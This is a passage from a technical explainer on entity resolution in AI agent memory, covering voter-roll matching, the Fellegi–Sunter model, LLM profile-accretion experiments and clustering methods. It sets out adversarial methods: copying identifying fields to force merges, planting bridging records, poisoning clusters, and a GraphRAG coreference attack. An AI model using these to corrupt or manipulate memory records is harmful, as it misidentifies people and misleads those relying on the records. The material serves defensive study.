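| Both | 7 | 1,476 | 0.5% |
| Only the earlier one | 2,542 | 1,678 | 60% |
| Only the later one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 | 79% |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 | 82% |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 | 74% |

Every pair in the table matched on the same fields, yet the chance that it was one person ranges from 82% to 0.5%. Many people who move leave an old registration behind but almost never vote with both, whereas two different people often both vote. Among pairs in which both registrations were used to vote, the base rate (the proportion of true matches before anyone compares the fields) is so low that nearly every match is a coincidence. The 0.5% also supports the birthday model, which predicted about 0.6% for these states.

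Indiana had told its local registrars to cancel a registration if someone in another state had the same name and birthdate and a later registration date. In the Iowa data, canceling the earlier registration in every pair with the same digits would have put 2,542 legitimate votes at risk to prevent seven double votes, or more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote. Goel and colleagues caution that these pairs are not a random sample, but even with ten times as many double votes, the ratio would be about 36 to one.

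Those 2,542 matches were almost certainly correct, but the rule kept the wrong record, as Cognee's job can when it keeps the best-connected node. Some states record when a voter first registered and others when the voter last changed the registration, and a person who moves away and comes back may vote under the older registration. Without the digits to check, the rule would also have applied to pairs of different people, bringing the total to as many as 5,700 votes, or about 800 for each double vote. Officials would often be unable to check the digits, because they were missing for at least one registration in 65% of Iowa's pairs.

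### The case for matching across states

Double registration, unlike double voting, is common. In *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues applied a similar correction for chance to 203 million registrations from October 2020. They estimated that 6.1 million people, or 3.1% of voters, were registered in two states.

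Their figures also show how much a rare name helps. Among names that occurred exactly twice in the file, with the two registrations in different states and the same birth year, 87.5% of the pairs also agreed on day and month, compared with the 0.28% that chance would produce. Nearly every pair that agreed on the full birthdate must therefore have belonged to the same person.

To identify individual double registrants, the researchers added cell phone numbers. They matched people on name, gender, birth year and the first nine digits of the phone number, and held back the tenth digit and the birth month as a test. Two different people would agree on the digit, the month or both by chance 17.5% of the time (1 − 9/10 × 11/12). Among the matched pairs, 99.97% did, which implies that over 99.9% of the matches were correct. A developer could test a merge rule the same way, without known answers,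 by holding back a field and checking how often it agrees between matched records.

Dahl and colleagues found that people with two registrations tended to vote where the race was close or where the state mailed them a ballot automatically. They estimated that these choices moved 317,000 votes between states in 2020 but changed no state's result. At most 0.034% of registrations were involved in double voting.

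Matching has also led states to refer suspected double voters to prosecutors. *The Double Voting Problem* (von Spakovsky and Blair, 2020), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that Iowa referred nine after the 2018 election and that Ohio referred 18. Both states found them through the Electronic Registration Information Center, which lets member states compare their lists. A few votes can matter locally, since 86 Ohio elections between 2013 and 2017 were decided by a single vote and 56 were tied.

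This supports using matches as leads, but gives little support for canceling registrations automatically. Even among Dahl and colleagues' almost certain matches, 15% of people voted in the state where they had registered first, so a rule that always deleted the older registration would delete the one they had used to vote.

### Citizenship checks in 2025 and 2026

Many states have checked their voters against SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security system originally meant to check eligibility for government benefits. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, before SAVE's recent overhaul election offices had to enter an immigration number, name and birthdate for one person at a time, and request a manual search if the system did not confirm citizenship. States can now run whole voter rolls through it. The Philadelphia Inquirer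 (2026) reported that they had checked at least 67 million registrations by May 2026.

In December 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's results. SAVE flagged only 0.018% of voters as possible noncitizens, but 22% of those flagged turned out to be citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The 22% figure comes from four jurisdictions with detailed data (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*). The center thinks the true share is probably higher.

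If those rates held everywhere, checking one million voters would flag 180 people, about 40 of them citizens. Although SAVE would wrongly flag only one voter in 25,000, more than a fifth of its flags would be wrong. So few noncitizens are on the rolls that even a tiny error rate among citizens produces a large share of the flags.

However, the 22% does not measure how often false merges occur. The Washington Times (2026) described a filing in which U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs SAVE, told Congress that the most common errors involve citizens born abroad who never obtained an official record of citizenship, or immigrants' children who became citizens automatically and didn't update their records. In such cases the system can find the right person and still give the wrong answer, because the record is out of date. The agency's reported accuracy of 98% covers the manual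 reviews that the newspaper described, not the automatic flags.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what officials do next. The Texas Tribune found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 Texas counties, including all three people flagged in Duval County. The state had told counties to demand proof of citizenship and remove anyone who didn't respond. Some other states suspend flagged voters immediately. The Bipartisan Policy Center considers SAVE useful as a first screen if officials check its noncitizen results against other information.

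The same arithmetic applies to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026), which linked voter records to federal files and counted over 128 million citizens and 24,000 noncitizens among those who voted. If the linkage or the federal files were wrong for 0.02% of citizens, that would be about 25,600 people, more than the noncitizen count. According to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), election and data experts have questioned the analysis, and career staff at the bureau did not carry it out.

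### The Fellegi–Sunter model

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a general rule for deciding whether two records match, and much of record linkage still rests on it. The rule uses two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because of typing errors, nicknames and outdated details.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It measures coincidence.

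The ratio *m*/*u* measures how strongly agreement on a field favors a match. If the field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*) instead. When errors and coincidences in one field are independent of those in another, the ratios can be multiplied. Programs usually add the logarithms of the ratios, called weights, instead.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
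| Name | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 9,500 | 0.05 |
| Birthdate | 0.95 | 1/18,250 | 17,338 | 0.05 |
| Last four digits of Social Security number | 0.95 | 1/10,000 | 9,500 | 0.05 |

Suppose a person's record has one true counterpart among 100 million others. Before any fields are compared, the odds that a particular one of those records is the counterpart, called the prior odds, are one in 100 million. If the name and birthdate both agree, the combined ratio is 9,500 × 17,338, or about 165 million. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 1.65 / 2.65, or about 0.62.

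Counting people gives the same answer. With a *u* of 0.0001, about 10,000 of the 100 million people have this name, and on average 0.55 of them also have this birthdate by coincidence. The true counterpart agrees on both fields with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, so its share of the expected matches is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.55), or 0.62.

The review band originated in Fellegi and Sunter's rule, which sets a threshold on the total weight at each end of the band. The designer first limits how often the program may link records of different people and how often it may fail to link records of the same person. As Binette and Steorts explain, Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given limits on those two errors, no other rule leaves fewer pairs to review. The thresholds should depend on how much harm each error does.

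With thresholds equivalent to probabilities of 0.10 and 0.99, the example goes to review. If the reviewer obtains the last four digits, the probability rises to 0.9999 if they agree and falls to 0.08 if they disagree. The error limits have to be very strict when there are many comparisons. A rule that wrongly links one in a million pairs of different people would still attach about 100 strangers to a record compared with 100 million others.

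The same calculation shows why a fixed threshold can work in a small memory and fail in a large one. If an agent knows 1,000 people and a newly mentioned person is one of them, a full-name match with a ratio of 9,500 gives a 0.90 probability that the match is correct. If the agent knows 100,000 people, the probability falls to 0.09. Neo4j's formula would give the names the same spelling score in both cases.

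Requiring exact agreement on every field has the opposite problem of missing true matches. If each of five fields independently agrees in 95% of true matches (*m* = 0.95), all five agree in only 77%. Georgia had an "exact match" law under which a typing error or a different spelling in a driver's license or Social Security record could put a voter's registration on hold. Binette and Steorts cite research showing that such a rule could mainly affect non-white voters.

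#### How well the model holds up

The approach can work well when the records contain enough detail. In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues used an earlier version to link Canadian birth records to marriage records by comparing both spouses' family names, initials and birthplaces. Accuracy studies found that it detected about 98.3% of the true matches and that 0.7% of its links were wrong.

Programs usually estimate *m* and *u* from patterns of agreement in the data or from pairs that people have classified by hand. A single *u* for all names can be far too high or too low for a particular name. In the example above, the probability of a match would rise from 0.62 to 0.99 if only 100 of the 100 million people had the name, and drop to 0.25 if 50,000 had it. Fellegi and Sunter therefore allowed separate values for different names, so that agreement on "Xander" could count for more than agreement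 on "John".

Fields also often depend on each other. First names are linked to birth years, which is why the older double-voting method was off by a factor of ten. A field derived from another adds no new evidence, so counting both inflates the score. Dahl and colleagues could use phone numbers because the data vendor had attached them by name and address within each state's file, before anyone compared states. Binette and Steorts point out that the model treats each pair separately, although matches can form chains.

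Goel and colleagues chose not to classify individual pairs of records as double votes. Previous researchers had linked voter records when the probability that they belonged to the same person passed a threshold of 0.75 to 0.95. Here, that probability was below 0.05 for records that matched on name and birthdate, so no sensible threshold would have linked any of the pairs, even though some were real double votes.

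### How accurate any method can be

Some records don't contain enough information for any software to tell apart the people they describe. Johndrow, Lum and Dunson (2017), in *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering*, considered two complete lists of the same population that share only a name field. If *n* people have the same name, a program can do no better than pair their records at random. Each record then has a 1/*n* chance of being paired correctly, so on average one link per name is correct, and the expected share of correct links is the number of distinct names divided by the number of people.

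Using Census Bureau name frequencies, the researchers calculated a share of 28% for the United States. The calculation assumes that first and last names are independent. They aren't, so the true share is probably lower. The population is so large that the probability of getting even 29% right by luck is less than one in 10⁵¹.

Their other main result concerns errors in the data. They imagined *N* people whose true values on some measurement are evenly spaced along a line of length ℓ, and records that contain random errors with standard deviation σ. Even a program that knows all the true values, and assigns each record to the nearest one, is right with probability

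2Φ(ℓ / 2*N*σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the typical error is a quarter of the gap between neighbors, the program is right 95% of the time. Doubling the number of people on the same line halves the gaps and reduces this to 68%, and doubling it again reduces it to 38%. The records are no less accurate than before, but there are more people with whom to confuse each one.

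More fields help, because people who are close on one measurement may be far apart on another. A reliable unique identifier avoids the problem entirely. The result therefore limits how well names, dates and descriptions can tell people apart, and it is consistent with Newcombe's success with several fields per couple. As an agent's memory grows, it may need better identifiers just to stay as accurate.

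Totals can be right even when the individual links are wrong. In a simulation modeled on counts of war dead, Johndrow and colleagues estimated how many people were missing from every list. The accuracy of the estimates stayed about the same even as the share of correct links fell sharply. Goel and colleagues similarly estimated the number of double votes without knowing who had cast them. But an agent that has to send Maya Chen's contract to the right address needs the individual link to be correct.

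### Why the model fails against an imitator

All of these calculations assume that different people's records agree only by coincidence. If someone deliberately copies another person's name and birthdate into a record, the probability that each field agrees despite the records belonging to different people rises to 1, from 0.0001 for the name and 1/18,250 for the birthdate. The combined ratio then falls from 165 million to 0.95 × 0.95 / 1, or about 0.90.

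A ratio of 1 would mean agreement was no evidence either way. At 0.90, agreement counts very slightly against a match, because genuine records sometimes contain errors and a careful copy does not.

If an imitator adds one record that copies both fields in the earlier example, the probability that a matching record is genuine drops from 0.62 to 0.37. The 100 million records now contain, on average, 0.90 true counterparts and 0.55 coincidental matches, plus the copy. If the imitator also knows the last four digits of the Social Security number and copies them, comparing that field too removes nearly all the coincidental matches but not the copy, and the probability is 0.46. The probability can't exceed one half, however many copied fields the software compares.

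A program that uses the ordinary values of *u* would still calculate 0.9999 for the three fields and merge the records automatically. The review band would miss a good copy because it catches pairs with weak evidence, and a good copy looks like strong evidence. Estimating *u* from more data doesn't help if the data contain only accidental matches. Giving rare names more weight helps guard against coincidence, but it makes copying a rare name more effective.

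An imitator still has to know what to copy. If the last four digits are secret, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so that field keeps its full value as evidence. Names and birthdates offer little protection because public voter files contain both. Much of what an agent would use to recognize Maya Chen, such as her employer, job title and colleagues, may be on a company website or in an email signature. A field's value against an imitator depends on who could have supplied it, not on how rare it is in the population.

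Someone who wants to keep two records apart can exploit *m* in the same way. A value of 0.95 allows for accidental errors in 5% of genuine matches, but not for a person who deliberately gives a false birthdate. If the names agree but the birthdate has been changed, the posterior odds in the example fall from 1.65:1 to about 1:210,000, and the program leaves the records separate without human review. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would miss voters who did this, but think states limit the problem by checking registrations against other government databases. An agent that learns about people from messages often has no such database to check.

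## How a growing profile attracts wrong matches

The calculations for voter rolls compared two records at a time. An agent's memory often compares a new mention with everything it has stored about an entity, which may come from dozens of messages. The extra detail helps a little in telling people apart, but it also makes the entity more likely to be matched with records that belong to someone else, and each wrong record can then lead to more wrong matches.

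Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this effect profile accretion in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*. In their experiments, the more records a language model was shown in an entity's profile, the less evidence it needed to add another.

### Sixteen records instead of one

The researchers needed records whose true owners they knew, so they used FOPPA, a database of French public contracts awarded from 2010 to 2020. Most of its suppliers have a registration number that includes the SIREN, a nine-digit code that identifies the legal entity. A large company may appear many times under different branches and versions of its name, and 266 companies had at least 17 records each.

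For each company, the researchers showed a model 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the company's records, described them as verified, and asked whether a new record belonged to the same legal entity. Each record gave a name, city and postcode but no registration number. The new record was either another genuine record of the company or one of two records from different companies with similar names. The new record stayed the same as the profile grew, so any change in the answer came from the profile.

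The table shows the percentage of new records that each model accepted. The middle column shows how many wrong records each model would accept under a simpler rule, where it judges the new record against each of the 16 records separately and accepts it if it finds at least one match.

| Model | Wrong records, 1 shown | Wrong records, 16 shown | Wrong records, one "yes" in 16 is enough | Genuine records, 1 shown | Genuine records, 16 shown |
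|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 25.0 | 29.3 | 22.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 37.6 | 25.4 | 22.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4 | 33.8 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 81.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4 | 24.1 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5 | 24.5 | not tested | 11 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 | not tested | 0 | 53 |

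All eight models accepted far more wrong records when they were shown 16 genuine ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, 173 of the 532 wrong records went from rejected to accepted, and only one went from accepted to rejected. Leaving out wrong records with exactly the same name as a genuine one made little difference to the pattern, and the model's acceptance rate for wrong records still rose from 2.1% to 23.4%.

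With the larger profile, the models also recognized many more genuine records. To test whether they were judging better or just accepting more records, Han and colleagues calculated how often a model rated a random genuine record above a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Qwen2.5-32B improved only from 0.72 to 0.80, so most of the change came from accepting records more readily.

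The researchers then raised the acceptance threshold for 16-record profiles until the models accepted no more wrong records than they had with one-record profiles. At that threshold, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 15.4% of the genuine records, fewer than the 22.6% it recognized from a single record. Only Qwen3-32B clearly improved with the larger profile, from 42.5% to 51.6%.

### What the extra records contribute

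A longer prompt doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers repeated a company's first record 16 times, which added length but no information, five of the six open-weight models accepted fewer wrong records. Qwen2.5-32B's rate fell from 4.5% to 1.7%. The rate for the sixth model, Mistral-24B, rose from 0.4% to 1.5%. Reversing the order of 16 different records changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

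To explain this, Han and colleagues draw on psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that two things seem more alike the more features they share and less alike the more features only one of them has. Each record added to a company's profile brings another city, legal form or word that an unrelated company might share, while that other company's distinctive features stay the same. Similarly, a stranger called M. Chen is more likely to have something in common with Maya Chen's profile if it lists three cities, two employers and a dozen colleagues.

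With more records, there is also a greater chance that one will look convincing by itself. The middle column of the table allows for this, but Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-24B still exceeded it. They accepted some companies that they would have rejected if given any one of the 16 records alone. Qwen2.5-32B assigned 31.6% of wrong records a probability above 0.99 when given the full profile, compared with 11.3% when given only the most similar of the 16 records. A review band would miss errors made with such high confidence.

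Two simple changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. Telling the models to look for evidence of a different company improved the balance of errors for Qwen2.5-14B but made Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2-32B accept more wrong records. Showing only the last four records lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B accepted wrong records from 36.8% to 29.9%. That was still far above the 4.5% rate with one record, because most of the increase had already appeared with four.

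Adding street addresses to the French records didn't remove the effect either, but it was absent for Czech and Bulgarian companies, whose records also included full addresses. With only one record stored, the models recognized 77% to 99% of genuine records for those companies, compared with 3% to 42% for French ones. Accretion therefore seems to depend on how well one record identifies its owner. An agent's memory may be closer to the French case because messages often give only a name and an employer, though the study did not test people or conversations.

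### One intruder lets in others

Next, the researchers tested what happens after a false merge. They replaced one genuine record in a profile with an intruder, a record from another company, and asked about a second record from that company. For 276 such queries, they compared the answers with those for an entirely genuine profile of the same size.

All six open-weight models accepted a second wrong record more often when the profile already contained one. With four records in the profile, Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance rate rose from 30.8% to 55.1%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 33.0% to 64.9%. The effect persisted when the profile held 15 genuine records alongside the first wrong one. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate rose from 7.5% to 14.2%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 11.3% to 17.0%, which could be chance, but with reasoning on it rose from 13.2% to 24.5%.

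Including a record from a different entity in a profile increased errors even with the Czech and Bulgarian records, where larger profiles had not. With one such record among four, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate rose from 2.4% to 67.5%.

The models' answers are partly reasonable, because the prompt described every record in the profile as verified. If Marcus Chen's job at Calder Freight is recorded as a verified fact about Maya, another message about Calder fits her profile. A memory system creates the same situation when it gives a model the stored profile without marking which parts came from uncertain merges.

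### Linking records as they arrive

To see how these errors add up, Han and colleagues had the models sort 2,572 records of 404 legal entities, arranged in 80 groups of easily confused names. The software took the records in random order and compared each one with the three existing clusters whose names were most similar. It added the record to the best match if the model gave a probability above 0.5, and otherwise started a new cluster.

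The researchers measured precision, the share of pairs in the same cluster that belonged together, and recall, the share of pairs belonging together that ended up in the same cluster. With only the first record of each cluster as input, Qwen2.5-32B had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.14. Adding up to 15 of the latest records left precision almost unchanged at 0.75 and raised recall to 0.32. Qwen2.5-14B also made more matches with the added records, but its precision fell further, from 0.74 to 0.61.

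A developer could easily overlook that loss because F1, the usual summary score, combines precision and recall, and it was higher with the larger profile for all six models. Comparing the new record with each stored record separately and using the highest score gave Qwen2.5-14B a precision of 0.71, but a recall of 0.26 instead of 0.45. It also took more calls to the model.

The most effective remedy was to use labeled examples to raise the acceptance threshold until precision matched that of the version that showed only the first record. Five models then found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as that version. There was no detectable loss of precision, but the test could not rule out a loss of several points for some models. A later recheck of cluster members took about a quarter more model calls and did not improve F1.

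Agent developers may find this remedy hard to copy, because Han and colleagues used registration numbers to label their examples and few agent memories have anything similar. Probabilities can also be too coarse for setting a threshold. In clusters of eight or more records, 83% of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong decisions had a probability of at least 0.9999. The researchers therefore recommend using the model's log-odds, which still differ when the probabilities all round to 1.

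Another option is to have a model sort a whole set of records into groups. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a system and tests how the size of the set and the order of the records affect the result. When Han and colleagues tried prompts in this style, the models left out more genuine records as the set grew but did not accept more wrong ones, so false splits replaced false merges.

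### Chains and bridging records

Software without a language model can also build a mixed profile. Suppose record A matches B at 0.92, B matches C at 0.91, and the merge threshold is 0.90. Many systems then apply transitive closure, which puts all three records in one entity even if A and C score only 0.40 against each other.

B is a bridging record, one that connects records of different things. Vague records are especially likely to become bridges. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the retailer Walmart, gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. Their addresses and phone numbers differ, but a third record contains only the name. It scores 0.91 against the Portland restaurant and 0.88 against the Seattle one because it has no address or phone number that could conflict with either. The software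 then merges the two restaurants without comparing them directly. Graphiti can join Maya and Marcus through "M. Chen" in the same way.

The damage can grow quickly with the number of records. On a benchmark of five million records, Pavani and colleagues got an F1 of 0.667 without following chains of matches. Following them, which is called transitive closure, reduced F1 to 0.002 because common values such as names connected huge numbers of unrelated records. On a smaller set of scientific citations, however, transitive closure raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by connecting genuine variants that didn't resemble one another directly.

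They suggest that following chains is safe when over 90% of the initial matches are correct. But in their own results for a set of place names, following chains lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771, even though 99.4% of the initial matches were correct.

Their remedy, verified merge, starts with small clusters and runs a check before merging any two. The software picks up to three typical records from each cluster and compares each record from one with each record from the other. If any pair scores below the threshold or breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on merging restaurants with different phone numbers, the clusters stay separate. In the Sakura Sushi example, this check adds the missing comparison between the Portland and Seattle records.

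Verified merge raised F1 on the place names to 0.972. On about 194,000 music records, it scored 0.277, compared with zero for transitive closure and 0.540 for the method that never followed chains. The underlying matches were too unreliable for more comparisons to fix. For people, such a check could also cause false splits, because a person's older and newer records may correctly list different employers or addresses.

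### Why the order of arrival matters

An agent usually has to assign a mention to an entity before it has seen later messages, so the same records and threshold can give different results depending on the order in which the records arrive. Suppose the agent adds each new record to the entity containing the most similar stored record, as long as the score is at least 0.90. If A, B and C arrive in that order, B joins A, and C then joins them because it matches B. If C arrives before B, it scores only 0.40 against A and gets its own entity. B then joins A, leaving two entities.

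*Incremental Record Linkage* (Gruenheid, Dong and Srivastava, 2014) shows how later records can also expose an earlier mistake. In its example, a record for the Starbucks at 340 Mission Street in San Francisco lists the phone number of the Starbucks at number 123, and the software clusters it with three records for number 123. When two more records for number 123 arrive, the record for number 340 stands out, and an algorithm that can revise its clusters moves it out, while one that can only add records leaves it there.

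The researchers compared these approaches on 1,916 citation records, which they removed and added back in batches. The version that only added records to clusters reached an average F1 of 0.722, compared with 0.811 for reclustering everything after each batch. Their algorithm, which could also split clusters and move records between them, reached 0.837 and took about a fifth as long as reclustering everything. An agent can revise the entities in its memory this way only if it has kept the original mentions separate.

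### Adding points to break a clustering

Security researchers studied bridges deliberately planted between clusters years before agents had memories. They mainly attacked single-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members. With a fixed cutoff distance, this method puts every chain of sufficiently close records into one cluster, as transitive closure does.

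Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, placed artificial points midway between neighboring clusters. This mainly split the clusters, although the researchers had expected it to merge them. In a simple two-dimensional test with 80 points in four clusters, adding 20 points increased the number of clusters to between 7 and 14. In a test with 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, adding about two images increased the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the maximum the researchers allowed. Each resulting cluster still contained images of almost only one digit.

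The way the clusters were chosen probably explains this. After each added point, the algorithm could select a new cutoff, and it chose the one that produced clusters closest to the originals. A stricter cutoff separates clusters that a bridge has joined, but it also cuts weak links within genuine clusters. An operator who raises the merge threshold after several false merges could cause the same kind of damage, splitting many correct entities to separate a few wrong ones.

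In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues later attacked Malheur, a tool that groups malicious programs by their behavior. This time they set the cutoff beforehand and kept it fixed, and the bridges did merge the clusters. Adding 2% more samples, or about 30 programs, reduced 40 clusters to five, and adding 5% left one.

The attack was weaker on a newer set of malware, where some bridging samples landed too far from the clusters they were supposed to connect. Randomly chosen samples had no real effect on either set. In both the 2013 and 2014 experiments, the simulated attacker knew all the data and exactly how the algorithm worked, so the results show the worst case.

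### Clustering methods that break chains

Better clustering can remove some bridges by examining the links around them. Binette and Steorts describe one approach, correlation clustering, which looks for the grouping with the most links inside clusters and the fewest between them. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard and takes far too long on large data, so programs use approximations.

In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods, including transitive closure, on three artificial datasets and 6.9 million records from South Africa's national HIV laboratory data. They tuned each method for its best overall accuracy. The table shows results for an artificial set of 50,000 records of historical people and for the HIV records. "Correct" is the share of a method's matches that were right, and "found" is the share of true matches it found.

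| Method | Historical people: correct | Historical people: found | HIV records: correct | HIV records: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive closure | 94.3% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Center, basic version | 99.1% | 56.2% | 97.0% | 77.6% |
| Center, adapted | 97.0% | 86.8% | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Label propagation, adapted | 94.6% | 91.4% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Leiden, adapted, better of two versions | 95.2% | 91.2% | 95.9% | 95.1% |

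The center method picks one record as the center of each cluster and adds only records that link directly to it. This prevents long chains, but the basic version missed 44% of the true matches among the historical people, compared with 18% for transitive closure. It also fails if the bridging record, B, becomes the center, since A and C both link directly to it.

Label propagation gives every record its own label and then repeatedly changes each label to the most common one among the record's neighbors. Leiden moves records between clusters to make each cluster densely connected. Louvain, an older method that works similarly to Leiden, did about as well. All three found many more true matches than transitive closure, with no higher share of wrong matches. Transitive closure lost many true links because it needed a high threshold to avoid chains (0.93 for the historical people). The other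 methods could accept a weaker link if the surrounding records supported it.

Label propagation needs no labeled data for tuning, but its results vary more between runs. Across five runs on the HIV records, 4.7% of its clusters changed, compared with less than 1% of Leiden's.

These methods need several records per person to recognize a bridge. One version of Leiden merges two clusters if the total weight of the links between them exceeds a constant, γ, times the number of record pairs between them. Before Lauren and colleagues adapted the method, their best γ for the HIV records was 0.12. Suppose a single link of weight 0.91 connects two groups of three records. With nine pairs between the groups, the threshold is 9 × 0.12 = 1.08, so they don't merge. With two records in each group, there are four pairs and the threshold is 0.48, so they do.

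The same version would merge A, B and C from the earlier example. C's links to the other two add up to 0.91 + 0.40 = 1.31, far above 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. An agent that has heard of most people only once or twice would therefore get little protection.

The adaptation in the table creates another opening for bridges. Before clustering, the researchers removed very weak links, and afterward they merged any clusters connected by a very strong link. The second step recovers genuine matches with few other supporting links, such as some nicknames, and it greatly reduced how many matches the center method missed. For Leiden on the HIV records, a single link of at least 0.99 was enough to merge two clusters. Such a link rarely occurs between two different people by accident, but someone who knows how links are scored could write a record to produce one.

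## Records written to force a merge or a split

Someone can often change a particular merge decision by adding a single record. To keep two true records apart, they need to include a detail that conflicts with one of them. To join records that don't belong together, they need to include a detail the software accepts as a sign of identity, such as a name or an email address.

### One wrong phone number

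*Managing Information Leakage* (Whang and Garcia-Molina, 2011) develops forced splits as a way to protect privacy. In its example, Alice has a name, an address, a phone number, a credit card number and a Social Security number. An online vendor knows her name, address and card number. Her employer knows everything except the card number. If the two companies pool their data, their software can match the names and addresses, find no conflicts, and join the records into one that contains all five details.

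To prevent this, Alice gives the vendor another record with her real name, address and card number, but a wrong phone number. The vendor's software merges it with her earlier record, so the vendor's profile of Alice now includes a phone number that differs from the one her employer has. When the companies pool their data, the software treats the conflict as a sign that the profiles belong to two different people and keeps them apart. Alice has used a merge inside the vendor's data to prevent a merge between the companies' profiles, without changing either of the true records.

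Whang and Garcia-Molina measure how much a profile reveals with two ratios. Recall is the share of Alice's true details that the profile contains, and precision is the share of the profile's details that are true. They define leakage as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which reaches 1 only if the profile contains everything about Alice and nothing false. In the example, the figures are as follows.

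| Profile | True details | False details | Precision | Recall | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's, before the false record | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Employer's | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Both joined, without the false record | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vendor's, after the false record | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The trick works only if the match function counts a conflict as evidence against a match. If it ignored conflicts, the software would still join the two profiles into one with five true details and one false one. Leakage would then be 0.91, so the wrong number would do little to protect Alice.

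A designer can rule out this kind of split by ensuring that a merged record still matches everything that either of its parts matched. Whang and Garcia-Molina call this property representativity. But the system may then ignore a conflicting detail that is the only evidence that two similar records belong to different people, such as a father and son with the same name.

The researchers also define a property that rules out bridging records. When it holds, two records that don't match still won't match after one of them absorbs a third. A simple match function that requires a fixed set of identifying fields to agree exactly has both properties. Anyone who knows Alice's identifying fields can still use a false record to add wrong details to her profile, but that record can't split her profile or join it to a stranger's.

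None of the memory systems described earlier compares phone numbers as a separate field when it matches people. At most, a wrong number might affect Neo4j's formula or Graphiti's language model as part of the surrounding text. Someone trying to split Maya Chen's record in these systems would probably have more success changing her name than her number.

### The most confusion for a limited budget

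If false records cost nothing, Alice could bury the truth under thousands of them. In practice, she has to register profiles and make up plausible details. Whang and Garcia-Molina therefore give each false record *r* a cost *C*(*r*) and look for the set of false records, *S*, that solves this problem:

minimize *L*(*p*, *M*, μ, *R* ∪ *S*), subject to Σ *C*(*r*) ≤ *C*_max.

Here *p* is the full set of Alice's true details, *M* and μ are the adversary's match and merge functions, *R* is the set of records already in the adversary's database, and *C*_max is Alice's budget. *L* is the highest leakage of any profile the adversary could build by starting from one record and repeatedly adding whatever matches.

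A false record can reduce leakage by adding wrong details to Alice's profile. It can also match both her profile and a stranger's, so that the software merges the two. The second method may take less effort, because the stranger's genuine details supply most of the wrong information. But it makes the best plan much harder to find, because Alice may have to consider every combination of unrelated records, and the problem is NP-hard. One proposed shortcut combines at most two unrelated records. An attacker doesn't need the best plan, and a good one may be easy to find.

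Alice has to guess what the adversary already knows and how its software matches records, and another of the paper's examples shows how much this matters. Alice wants to buy an app from one of two stores, both of which will ask for her name, phone number and second credit card. Both stores match records that share a name and either a card or a phone number. The first store has one earlier record, with her first card and her address. The new purchase doesn't match it, so the leakage stays at 0.75.

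The second store has two earlier records that it hasn't connected, one with Alice's first card and phone number and the other with her second card and address. The purchase matches both, so the store joins all three records and leakage rises from 0.75 to 1. Alice would have given both stores the same true information.

An attacker can use these methods as easily as someone protecting their privacy. Whang and Garcia-Molina mention what they call the mirror problem, in which an analyst uses entity resolution to learn about "bad guys" and wants to maximize leakage. A supplier who has twice failed to deliver could give a new phone number so that the studio's agent doesn't connect a new offer with the old complaints. A person hiding from a stalker might do the same, and software that has only the records can't distinguish the two.

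### Breaking the references in a document

An attacker can force a split without stating a false fact. Software that builds a graph from documents has to work out that "she", "the company" and a shortened name refer to things mentioned elsewhere. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked this step in GraphRAG, a method that turns documents into a graph and uses it to answer questions. GraphRAG divides the text into chunks, has a language model extract entities and relations from each, and combines the results. It then groups related entities and summarizes each group for the model that answers the questions.

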